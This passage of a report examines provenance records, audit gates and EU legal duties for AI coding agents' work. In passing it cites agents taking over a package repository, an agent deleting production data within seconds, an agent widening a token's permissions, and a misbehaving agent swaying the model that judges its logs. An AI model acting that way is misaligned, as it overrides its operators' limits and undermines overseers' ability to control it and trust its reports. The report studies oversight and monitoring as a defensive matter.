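Such marks were missing from most of the agents' commits in one mathematics project. Language models wrote all the formal proofs described in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) and made all 2,778 commits. Only 788 of the commits (28.4%) name an agent as author or co-author, and the other 1,990 look like human work. The team was not hiding the agents' role; in the early months, agents ran in the developers' own terminals and used whatever Git credentials they found there. The team set up separate agent accounts only later.

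Some projects now have rules for marking code written with an agent's help. The Linux kernel project asks contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the agent and model version. It forbids agents to add the "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify their right to contribute the code. Attested Delivery's *Recording AI Authorship in Provenance* recommends recording AI involvement in a dedicated line rather than the co-author field, because tools can silently change that field after the developer's last review.

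Even a correct "Assisted-by" line identifies the model but not the session. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent links its commits to session logs, but this works only for that agent, and only while GitHub keeps the logs.

### Agentic Process Evidence, step by step

Agentic Process Evidence, which Kainan and Hershman proposed in October 2026, is a signed statement that lists the agent sessions behind an outcome such as a commit. Both work for JFrog, which sells software for storing packages and controlling releases, and their design requires software of that type. They describe the components but report no results from running them.

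A collector program first captures the sessions. It can receive events from the harness, read the harness's own transcript, or sit between the harness and the models and tools it calls. In the example, the first of three sessions starts at 8:51:02 with a request for a token bucket. The agent reads the development guidelines, looks up the service's web addresses, writes a file called `rate_limit.py` and finishes at 8:52:05.

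The collector then has to link the sessions to a commit that doesn't exist yet. The sessions share a label based on the branch name, which keeps them grouped until the commit is made at 9:10:44, nearly 19 minutes after the first session ended. After the commit, the collector uploads the three logs and calculates a SHA-256 digest of each.

At 9:11:02 it creates the statement in the in-toto format, with commit `bf02510` as the subject. The predicate lists the location and digest of each log, the harness (Cursor 3.5.33), the model (Claude Opus 4.8), the tools, two guideline documents, ticket FIN-3678, and Ada as owner and reviewer. The signature exposes later edits to the statement, and the digests expose edits to the logs, but neither prevents someone from deleting a log.

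A registry stores the logs and the statement. Investigators can use it to retrieve the three sessions behind the commit, or to list every session that used a particular tool and every commit those sessions produced. The second search would help a company that learns one of its tool servers was malicious, because a tool server doesn't appear in the product's bill of materials. That search depends on the harness recording the right tool and version, which the agents affected by Plugin4Shell did not do.

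Finally, a program called a gate checks the evidence before the change is merged or released. It confirms that an authorised signer signed the statement, that the subject is the commit under review, and that every listed log matches its digest. It then applies the company's rules. The gate blocks the change if the statement is missing or any check fails. GitHub treats a required check as satisfied when it reports "skipped" or "neutral", so the gate has to report a failure when evidence is missing, rather than skip the change.

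The logs and the signing key must be out of the agent's reach. In the example, the logs are in Artifactory, JFrog's package registry. Kainan and Hershman note that the package repository that OpenAI's agents took over in July also ran on Artifactory. Agents need access to a package registry to install software, so a company that follows the example would be wise to keep session logs in a separate installation that its agents can't connect to.

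### Agent Trace

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) links lines of code to conversations with an AI. A record lists ranges of lines in a file and labels each range as human, AI, mixed or unknown. It can also give the model and a web address for the conversation. To trace line 50, for example, a developer uses Git to find the commit that last changed the line, looks up the record for that commit and finds the range that includes line 50.

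A record attached to a range of lines is more precise than a list of sessions for a whole commit. In the billing repair, it could link the line `contents: write` to the conversation in which the agent wrote it. It could also cover the 14 new packages. A package manager wrote their entries in the lock file, but the specification attributes the output of an agent's scripts to the agent. However, a line that an agent deleted has no number in the new file, so no record can be attached to it, even though deleting a security check could be the most important thing an agent did in a session.

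Much of the record is optional, including the commit, the model and the link to the conversation. The shortest valid example in the specification shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file at a certain time. The specification also doesn't require a signature or define where to store the records.

In late November 2026, Agent Trace was still at version 0.1.0, a request for comments dated January. Cognition's *Agent Trace* (2026) lists Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules and several other companies and products as supporters. In April, Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) rated the specification "Assess" and reported early interest from teams. At least one outside tool, *agent-trace CLI*, implements it and shares the records through Git notes, which attach information to a commit without changing it. None of these sources gives the number of projects that use the specification.

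### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), not to be confused with Hagar's tool, describes how an agent ran. It relies on processors that can isolate a program from the machine's administrator and sign a measurement of the loaded software. A company could use it to show a customer that an approved agent ran under an approved policy, even if the customer doesn't trust the company's administrators.

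The example record in *TRACE v0.1* contains the model, the hardware measurement, the sensitivity of the data, and digests of the policy and the tool calls, but it has no field for a commit. Kainan and Hershman write that version 0.2, which is still a draft, doesn't link the run to a commit or release either. An investigator who already had the order limiter's session log could use TRACE to check where and under which policy the agent ran, but couldn't use it to find the session from the vulnerable release.

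TRACE has the strongest institutional backing of these proposals. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, and the Linux Foundation (2026) took over its governance in August. The foundation's announcement reports nearly 135,000 downloads of the reference library in ten weeks, but automated systems also download packages, so there could be far fewer users. The announcement stated that an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI, would host the technical work. According to a correction in Infosecurity Magazine's *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*, the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE later removed all mentions of the group from their statements.

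*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for the conversation log itself. Birkholz, Heldt and Steele submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. It was a first draft from February, due to expire at the end of August.

### Project rules on evidence

A project can also specify what evidence must come with a change and refuse changes that lack it. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 50 GitHub projects for such rules in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*. Many had instructions for agents or scattered policies on AI, but none had a project-wide arrangement covering risk, evidence, responsibility and review together.

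One proposal is a file called an Agent Governance Manifest, which a project keeps beside its code. The file defines which parts of the project are risky and what a contributor must supply for each. The contributor's agent prepares the evidence, the contributor confirms it, and a maintainer decides whether to accept the change.

In a test, 15 reviewers identified the correct risk label in 37 of 38 tasks with the manifest's materials and in 15 of 37 without them. They rated the support at 6.14 out of 7 with the materials and 3.27 without. The test measured whether reviewers could work out how the project's rules classified a change, not whether they caught more faulty code.

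| Proposal | What it links | Status | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic Process Evidence | Agent sessions to a commit | Version 0.1, October 2026 | None reported |
| Agent Trace | Lines of code to conversations | Version 0.1.0, request for comments | Named supporters and an outside tool |
| TRACE | A run to its model, hardware, policy and tool calls | Version 0.2, draft | About 135,000 library downloads in ten weeks |
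| Agent Governance Manifest | A contribution to the evidence a project requires | Research prototype | Two tests with 15 people each |

The proposals could work together. A manifest could require a statement in JFrog's format, the statement could list logs from runs that TRACE had attested, and Agent Trace could identify the session responsible for a particular line. So far, only the approach in the first row would let an investigator trace the order limiter's commit to all three of its sessions.

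### Rules a program can check, and judgements it can't

Once the evidence is stored in fields, a program can answer many questions by checking them, and it will always reach the same answer for the same record. It can check whether the statement names an owner, whether the model is on an approved list, whether a person reviewed the change and whether the log contains a forbidden command. The company has to decide how the program should treat an empty field, such as the model, which is optional in JFrog's session log.

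A program can also require the owner and the reviewer to be different people. It would then block the order limiter, because Ada is both. Similarly, OpenFab, a development tool described by the TODO Group (2026), can require approval from a set number of people, so nobody can merge their own work alone.

Whether the agent stayed on task can be a matter of judgment. The ticket asked for a limit on orders and didn't mention a new library. One engineer might regard the library as a normal way to do the job, while another might say the agent should have asked. Kainan and Hershman suggest giving the log and the written policy to a model, which returns a verdict. The gate can then treat the verdict as a second signed statement that includes the model's name and version. In their example, a checker takes 15 seconds to judge that the order limiter's sessions aligned with three policies. The signature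 proves where the verdict came from, but the verdict may still be wrong.

Such errors matter most when real violations are rare. Suppose agents stray from the task in 10 of 1,000 changes. A checker that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will raise 9 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so about 15% of its alarms are correct. A company that blocked every flagged change would mostly block good work. If a person reviewed the flagged changes instead, they would soon learn to expect false alarms. The checker also reads text the agent wrote, which gives a misbehaving agent a chance to influence the verdict.

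Some questions that look like simple comparisons need judgement. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) measured how often a coding agent tested its work after its last edit, using 45 real sessions from Khan's own computer. Their first set of rules found no check in 42.1% of the stretches of work that changed code. Khan then read samples of the logs and saw that the agent often tested its work in ways the rules didn't recognise, such as loading the changed code to see whether it failed. Under the fourth set of rules, the share was 25.1%.

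Khan checked 30 of the cases that the final rules labelled untested and 30 that they labelled tested, and found that 25 and 29 of the labels, respectively, were correct. Corrected for these errors, the estimated share of untested cases is 23.4%, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. A gate that used the first set of rules would have blocked many changes that the agent had tested.

### Where the link can fail

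A statement with a valid signature can still be false. In JFrog's example, the session log records a digest for `rate_limit.py` after the agent writes it, but the value is the SHA-256 digest of an empty file. This is obviously a placeholder. If a real collector made the same mistake, though, the signature and the digest of the log itself would both be correct, and a gate would detect the error only if it compared the recorded digest with the file in the commit.

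The statement can also be incomplete. The gate blocks a change if a listed log is missing, but it can't detect that an unlisted log is missing. Suppose the developer of the order limiter asked a different agent, in a browser, which library to use. The collector on the developer's machine would not record that conversation. Even if it did, JFrog's definition covers only sessions that edited the committed code, so it would exclude a session used only to choose the library. *EVM-Anchored Provenance for AI-Assisted Code Evolution* (2026) proposes storing development records on a blockchain. This approach has a related weakness, because someone can fabricate a record before submitting it.

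Developers often rewrite commits, such as to combine several small ones or to move their work on top of a colleague's. The rewritten commit has a new identifier, so the old statement no longer applies to it. Kainan and Hershman avoid much of this problem by signing only after the commit reaches the company's main branch. That makes it harder to check the evidence before the merge, because the final commit may not exist until then. The gate would need one statement for the proposed commit and another that connects it to the merged one. Cursor leaves the handling of rewritten commits to whoever implements Agent Trace, but allows a digest for each range of lines, which can still match after the lines move. The digest stops matching if an automatic formatter changes the spacing.

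Several sessions can shape one change, sometimes over weeks. Khan and K S found 24 pairs of sessions in which the later one read a file that the earlier one had edited. Typically, 8.8 days passed between the edit and the later reading, and pairing sessions less than ten minutes apart identified only 6 of the 24. Grouping sessions by time would therefore miss most of these connections, and grouping them by branch name might too if the earlier work was on another branch. The 24 pairs are only possible causal links, because a session can read a file without the file affecting the result.

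Some of the evidence is on other companies' systems. In the specification's example, an Agent Trace record points to a conversation on Cursor's servers, and the link stops working if Cursor deletes the conversation. Copying the full log into the company's own registry solves this, but also copies any secrets in it. Khan and K S found text that looked like passwords or other credentials in 16 of the 45 sessions. Their own tool avoids the problem by storing no prompts, commands or file contents, but this leaves an investigator with no text that could explain why the agent chose the library. A company that wants to keep the text has to remove secrets before calculating the digest, because removing them later would make the log look altered.

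### What a trial would need to measure

Nobody has published a test of whether these records let an investigator find the right sessions. A trial could ask people to find every session behind a few hundred merged changes they hadn't worked on, using the new records for half the changes and ordinary logs for the rest. Researchers would count the sessions missed or wrongly included and measure the time taken. They would also assess how much the investigators could establish about who authorized each change and why it was made, since finding the log doesn't settle either question.

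To check the answers, the researchers need a list of sessions from a source other than the collector under test, possibly the AI provider's billing records. Without it, a poor collector could look excellent. If a collector captures 98% of sessions and a change typically involves three, it captures all three for 0.98<sup>3</sup>, or about 94%, of changes. The other 6% would pass the gate with valid signatures, because the statement would list only the sessions the collector had captured.

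The trial should include deliberate faults, such as an edited log, a combined commit, a session in an unapproved tool and an agent told to do something outside its task. The share of these faults that the gate catches means little unless the trial also measures the share of good changes it blocks. Some false blocks might come from strict format checks. In the second test by Gao and colleagues, contributors and their agents prepared 45 packages of evidence, all with correct risk and responsibility information, but only 41 passed a strict format check. A gate that required this check would have rejected four sound packages.

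Storing and checking the records may take little space and time. Khan and K S reduced 76.1 megabytes of logs to a hash-chained record of 15.2 megabytes, and a laptop checked the whole chain in about a third of a second. But those figures come from one developer and a record that leaves out the text. A company that keeps full logs also pays to store them, remove secrets from them and have a model read them, and its largest cost is probably staff time spent on changes the gate has stopped.

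The trial has to measure delay in the same way, from when a change is ready until it is merged, including the wait for a person to deal with an alarm. An average would hide the worst cases, so the trial should report the slowest changes separately. It should also count how often staff bypass the gate. They are most likely to do so for urgent repairs, which a tired developer may have written with an agent at night, and those changes would then have no evidence attached.

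## What records do laws and security agencies ask for?

A company that lets an ordinary coding agent change its software can largely decide how much of the agent's work to record. The European Union's AI Act requires logs only from AI systems it classes as high-risk, and coding agents usually aren't. Security agencies recommend much fuller records, but companies don't have to follow their advice.

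### The AI Act's duties on logging and oversight

The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops an AI system and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses the system in its work. A business that builds an agent for its own use can be both. Four articles cover records and oversight of high-risk systems.

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
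| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that people can oversee it effectively |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* calls for logs of events that help identify risks or major changes to the system, or that help the provider and deployer monitor it. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* points out that the AI Act doesn't specify which data to log. The Act is more precise about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

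The six-month minimum applies only to logs under the company's control, according to both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If an agent's conversations are on the provider's servers, the deployer may have nothing to keep. The minimum is also longer than some default retention periods. GitHub keeps audit events for agents for 180 days, but six months is 181 to 184 days, so a high-risk system that relied on those events would fall just short.

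Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the latest changes marked, includes the oversight duty. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. These powers help only if overseers have time to use them, and a stop button would probably not have prevented the PocketOS deletion, which took seconds.

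Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisational chart doesn't prove that they have these, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The IAPP lists better evidence: a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, what should trigger an intervention, a route for escalating problems and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. An ordinary GitHub approval provides little of this beyond the reviewer's name.

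### When the duties start

None of these four duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them in July, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It left the duties themselves unchanged and set two dates:

- 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, which Annex III of the Act lists. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples. The original date for this group was 2 August 2026.
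- 2 August 2028 for systems that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product, or are such a product themselves. Annex I lists the product laws, which cover medical devices, for example.

A system on the market before its date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### Why a coding agent isn't high-risk just because the product is

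Suppose a bank uses a coding agent to build an AI system that scores loan applicants. The scoring system is high-risk because it assesses people's credit. The agent isn't high-risk merely because it helps to build that system, since the Act classifies each AI system by its own intended purpose, as defined by its provider, and the agent's purpose is to write code.

Under the product route, an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product and that product needs an outside assessment. A coding agent can write software for a medical device without being part of the device. The European Union's amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or quality control, but include any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety. A lawyer might use this to argue that a coding agent is high-risk if its mistake could injure a patient,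 but the agent would still have to count as a component and not merely a tool used to make one.

In the bank's case, Article 12 would require logs from the scoring system once it was running. These could help explain a rejected loan application, but not why the agent had chosen a particular library months earlier. The Act also excludes most research, testing and development of AI systems before they reach the market.

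Two other provisions are more relevant to the agent's work. If the bank is the scoring system's provider, it must have written procedures for controlling and checking the design, and for testing the result. It therefore has to show how it checks code, whoever wrote it, but the Act doesn't require session logs from its tools. The bank must also have written agreements with companies that supply tools or services "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system", covering the information it needs to comply. It is debatable whether this includes a tool that only helped to write the system. If it does, the bank could use the agreement to demand records from the agent's supplier.

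An agent can itself be high-risk. An agent that a provider sells to control safety equipment in a power grid could fall under the Act, even if it does part of that job by writing code.

### Components and vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those built with coding agents. Manufacturers must check third-party components, including open-source ones, and fix vulnerabilities. They must also draw up a software bill of materials that covers at least the product's top-level dependencies.

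A bill of materials could meet that minimum and still omit the malicious package in the billing repair. The invoice library is a top-level dependency, but the package that steals credentials is an indirect dependency that came in through it. The duty to handle vulnerabilities would still apply to that package, so a manufacturer has good reason to list indirect dependencies too.

According to Better Regulation's *Article 71 Entry into force and application* (2024), most of the law applies from 11 December 2027, but Article 14 has applied since 11 September 2026. It requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours of learning about them. To meet that deadline, a company needs to find the affected releases quickly. Lock files and build records are more useful for this than session logs.

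None of these duties requires a record of how an agent selected a component. A session log could still be useful evidence if a regulator asked whether the manufacturer had checked a library properly. It might show the agent comparing versions and looking up known vulnerabilities, or installing the first package it found.

Under the European Union's amended AI Act, a high-risk system that meets the relevant Cyber Resilience Act requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The separate duties on logging and human oversight still apply.

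### Rules for public bodies and voluntary advice

The Australian Government has best-practice guidance on AI agents, which extends an existing technical standard and applies to its own agencies, not to private companies. Under the guidance, agencies should have clear decision points and approvals, and their AI agents should produce "transparent, auditable reasoning logs" that people can review. Agencies should also define what an agent's memory retains, where the information came from and when to delete it.

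Providers often withhold a model's full reasoning, and even the full reasoning may leave out what caused a decision. So an agency could follow the standard and still record the wrong explanation.

The Five Eyes guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is advice for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies. It recommends detailed logging by default, including:

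- each tool the agent used, the result and the information it retrieved, in a form people can read
- changes to agents' identities and permissions
- exchanges between agents, in a unified audit log
- agents' internal reasoning, decisions and use of memory.

To keep the record reliable, the guidance also says that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should approve any request to delete them. Several independent monitoring systems should compare agents' reports with system logs and flag differences between what an agent said it would do and what it did.

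Companies can already follow the advice to remove an agent's write access to its logs. The guidance also recommends interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal calculations, to make the reasoning behind decisions observable. This is harder to do because customers of a hosted model usually have no access to those calculations.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus has no legal force either. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe it as a scientific consensus, "not a policy document". It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. A companion report on managing agents' risks draws on AI developers' practices and makes auditability one of its ten principles. Traceable identity, legibility and human oversight are separate principles, so an agent with a full audit trail wouldn't necessarily satisfy them. Bengio and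 colleagues add that some of the ten are well established, while methods for systems of many agents are still being researched.

The table compares all five by the four questions of decision traceability.

| Source and status | What happened? | On whose authority? | Why? | Is the record complete and unaltered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: binding for high-risk systems from 2027 or 2028 | Automatic logs of events relevant to risk and monitoring | Competent overseers; logs must name reviewers only for some biometric systems | Overseers must be able to interpret the output; no duty to log reasons | Six months' storage; no specific duty to make logs tamper-evident |
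| Cyber Resilience Act: binding for products; reporting duty already in force | Components and vulnerabilities | The manufacturer is responsible for the product | No duty to record why an agent chose a component | No duty to keep agents' session logs |
| Australian Government: standard for its agencies | Auditable logs | Defined decision rights and approvals | Reasoning logs | Secure logs when shutting an agent down |
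| Australian Signals Directorate: voluntary advice | Tool use, results and exchanges between agents | Identities, permissions and chains of delegation | Reasoning and the sources of key claims | No write access for agents, independent monitoring, human approval of deletions |
| Bengio and colleagues: scientific consensus | Auditability | Traceable identity and human oversight | Legibility | No separate principle |

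A company could meet all the binding duties in the table and still be unable to explain why its agent chose a vulnerable library. If it also followed the Five Eyes guidance, it would have much better evidence of the cause, though not proof.

### What fuller logs cost

Fuller logs give attackers more to steal. The Australian Signals Directorate warns in its guidance that agent systems attract attackers because they gather prompts, company data and access keys in one place. A session log can copy all of these into a second place, and the logs that Khan and K S studied often seemed to include credentials. Short-lived credentials reduce the damage because a token in an old log no longer works. Companies can also remove secrets before storing the log, but a filter may miss an unusual password.

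Logs can contain personal data too. An agent repairing the billing service might open a real customer's invoice to reproduce an error, and the harness would save the customer's name and address in the log. Using invented test data avoids this. Where that isn't possible, the company can replace the name with a code and store the key separately, so investigators can still tell which log entries involve the same customer.

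Developers also lose privacy. A log of their prompts shows when they worked, what they didn't know and how often they changed their minds. If managers use it to judge performance, developers have a reason to ask questions in a tool the company doesn't log, which would make the record less complete. Under Article 26, employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. That duty won't normally cover a coding agent, but an AI system that rated developers from their session logs could count as high-risk under the Act's employment category. A company could reserve the logs for investigating incidents, restrict access to a small team and record every time someone opens one.

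Storage is probably the smallest burden. The session logs that Khan and K S studied averaged about 1.7 megabytes each. At that size, a company with 10,000 sessions a day would collect about 17 gigabytes a day, or 3.1 terabytes in six months, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. Finding anything in the logs is harder. The Five Eyes guidance describes agents' logs as often repetitive and loosely structured, and recommends methods that save space without losing critical information.

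### Keeping logs and deleting data

A company that wants to investigate old incidents needs to keep its logs, but EU data protection law bars it from keeping personal data longer than necessary. People can also ask for their data to be deleted, with some exceptions. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is subject to other laws, particularly those on data protection.

The AI Act sets no minimum retention period for an ordinary coding agent. The company therefore needs another justification, such as security, for keeping a developer's prompts or a customer's address. Six months may also be too short for an investigation, because a vulnerability can be discovered much later. One compromise is to keep the sessions that contributed to a release for as long as customers use it, and delete the others sooner.

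Companies can also delete the content of an entry but keep its digest. In the made-up hash chain for the billing repair, the company could delete the word "write" and keep the total value of its letters, 75. Anyone could still calculate 7 × 87 + 75 = 684 and confirm that the rest of the chain is intact.

However, someone who suspected that the deleted word was "write" or "read" could tell which, because "read" adds up to 28. Real digests have the same weakness when the content is easy to guess, such as a phone number. To prevent this, the company can add a long random value to each entry before calculating the digest, and delete that value along with the content. A regulator might still treat the digest as personal data if the company could link it to a person.

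The remaining digest shows only that an entry existed, so a company could use a privacy request as an excuse to delete evidence against itself. It should record who approved each deletion, when and why, ideally in a log that another organisation can check. Storing small pieces of content separately also helps, because the company could then delete a customer's address from the billing session without losing the error message that led the agent to widen the token's permissions.
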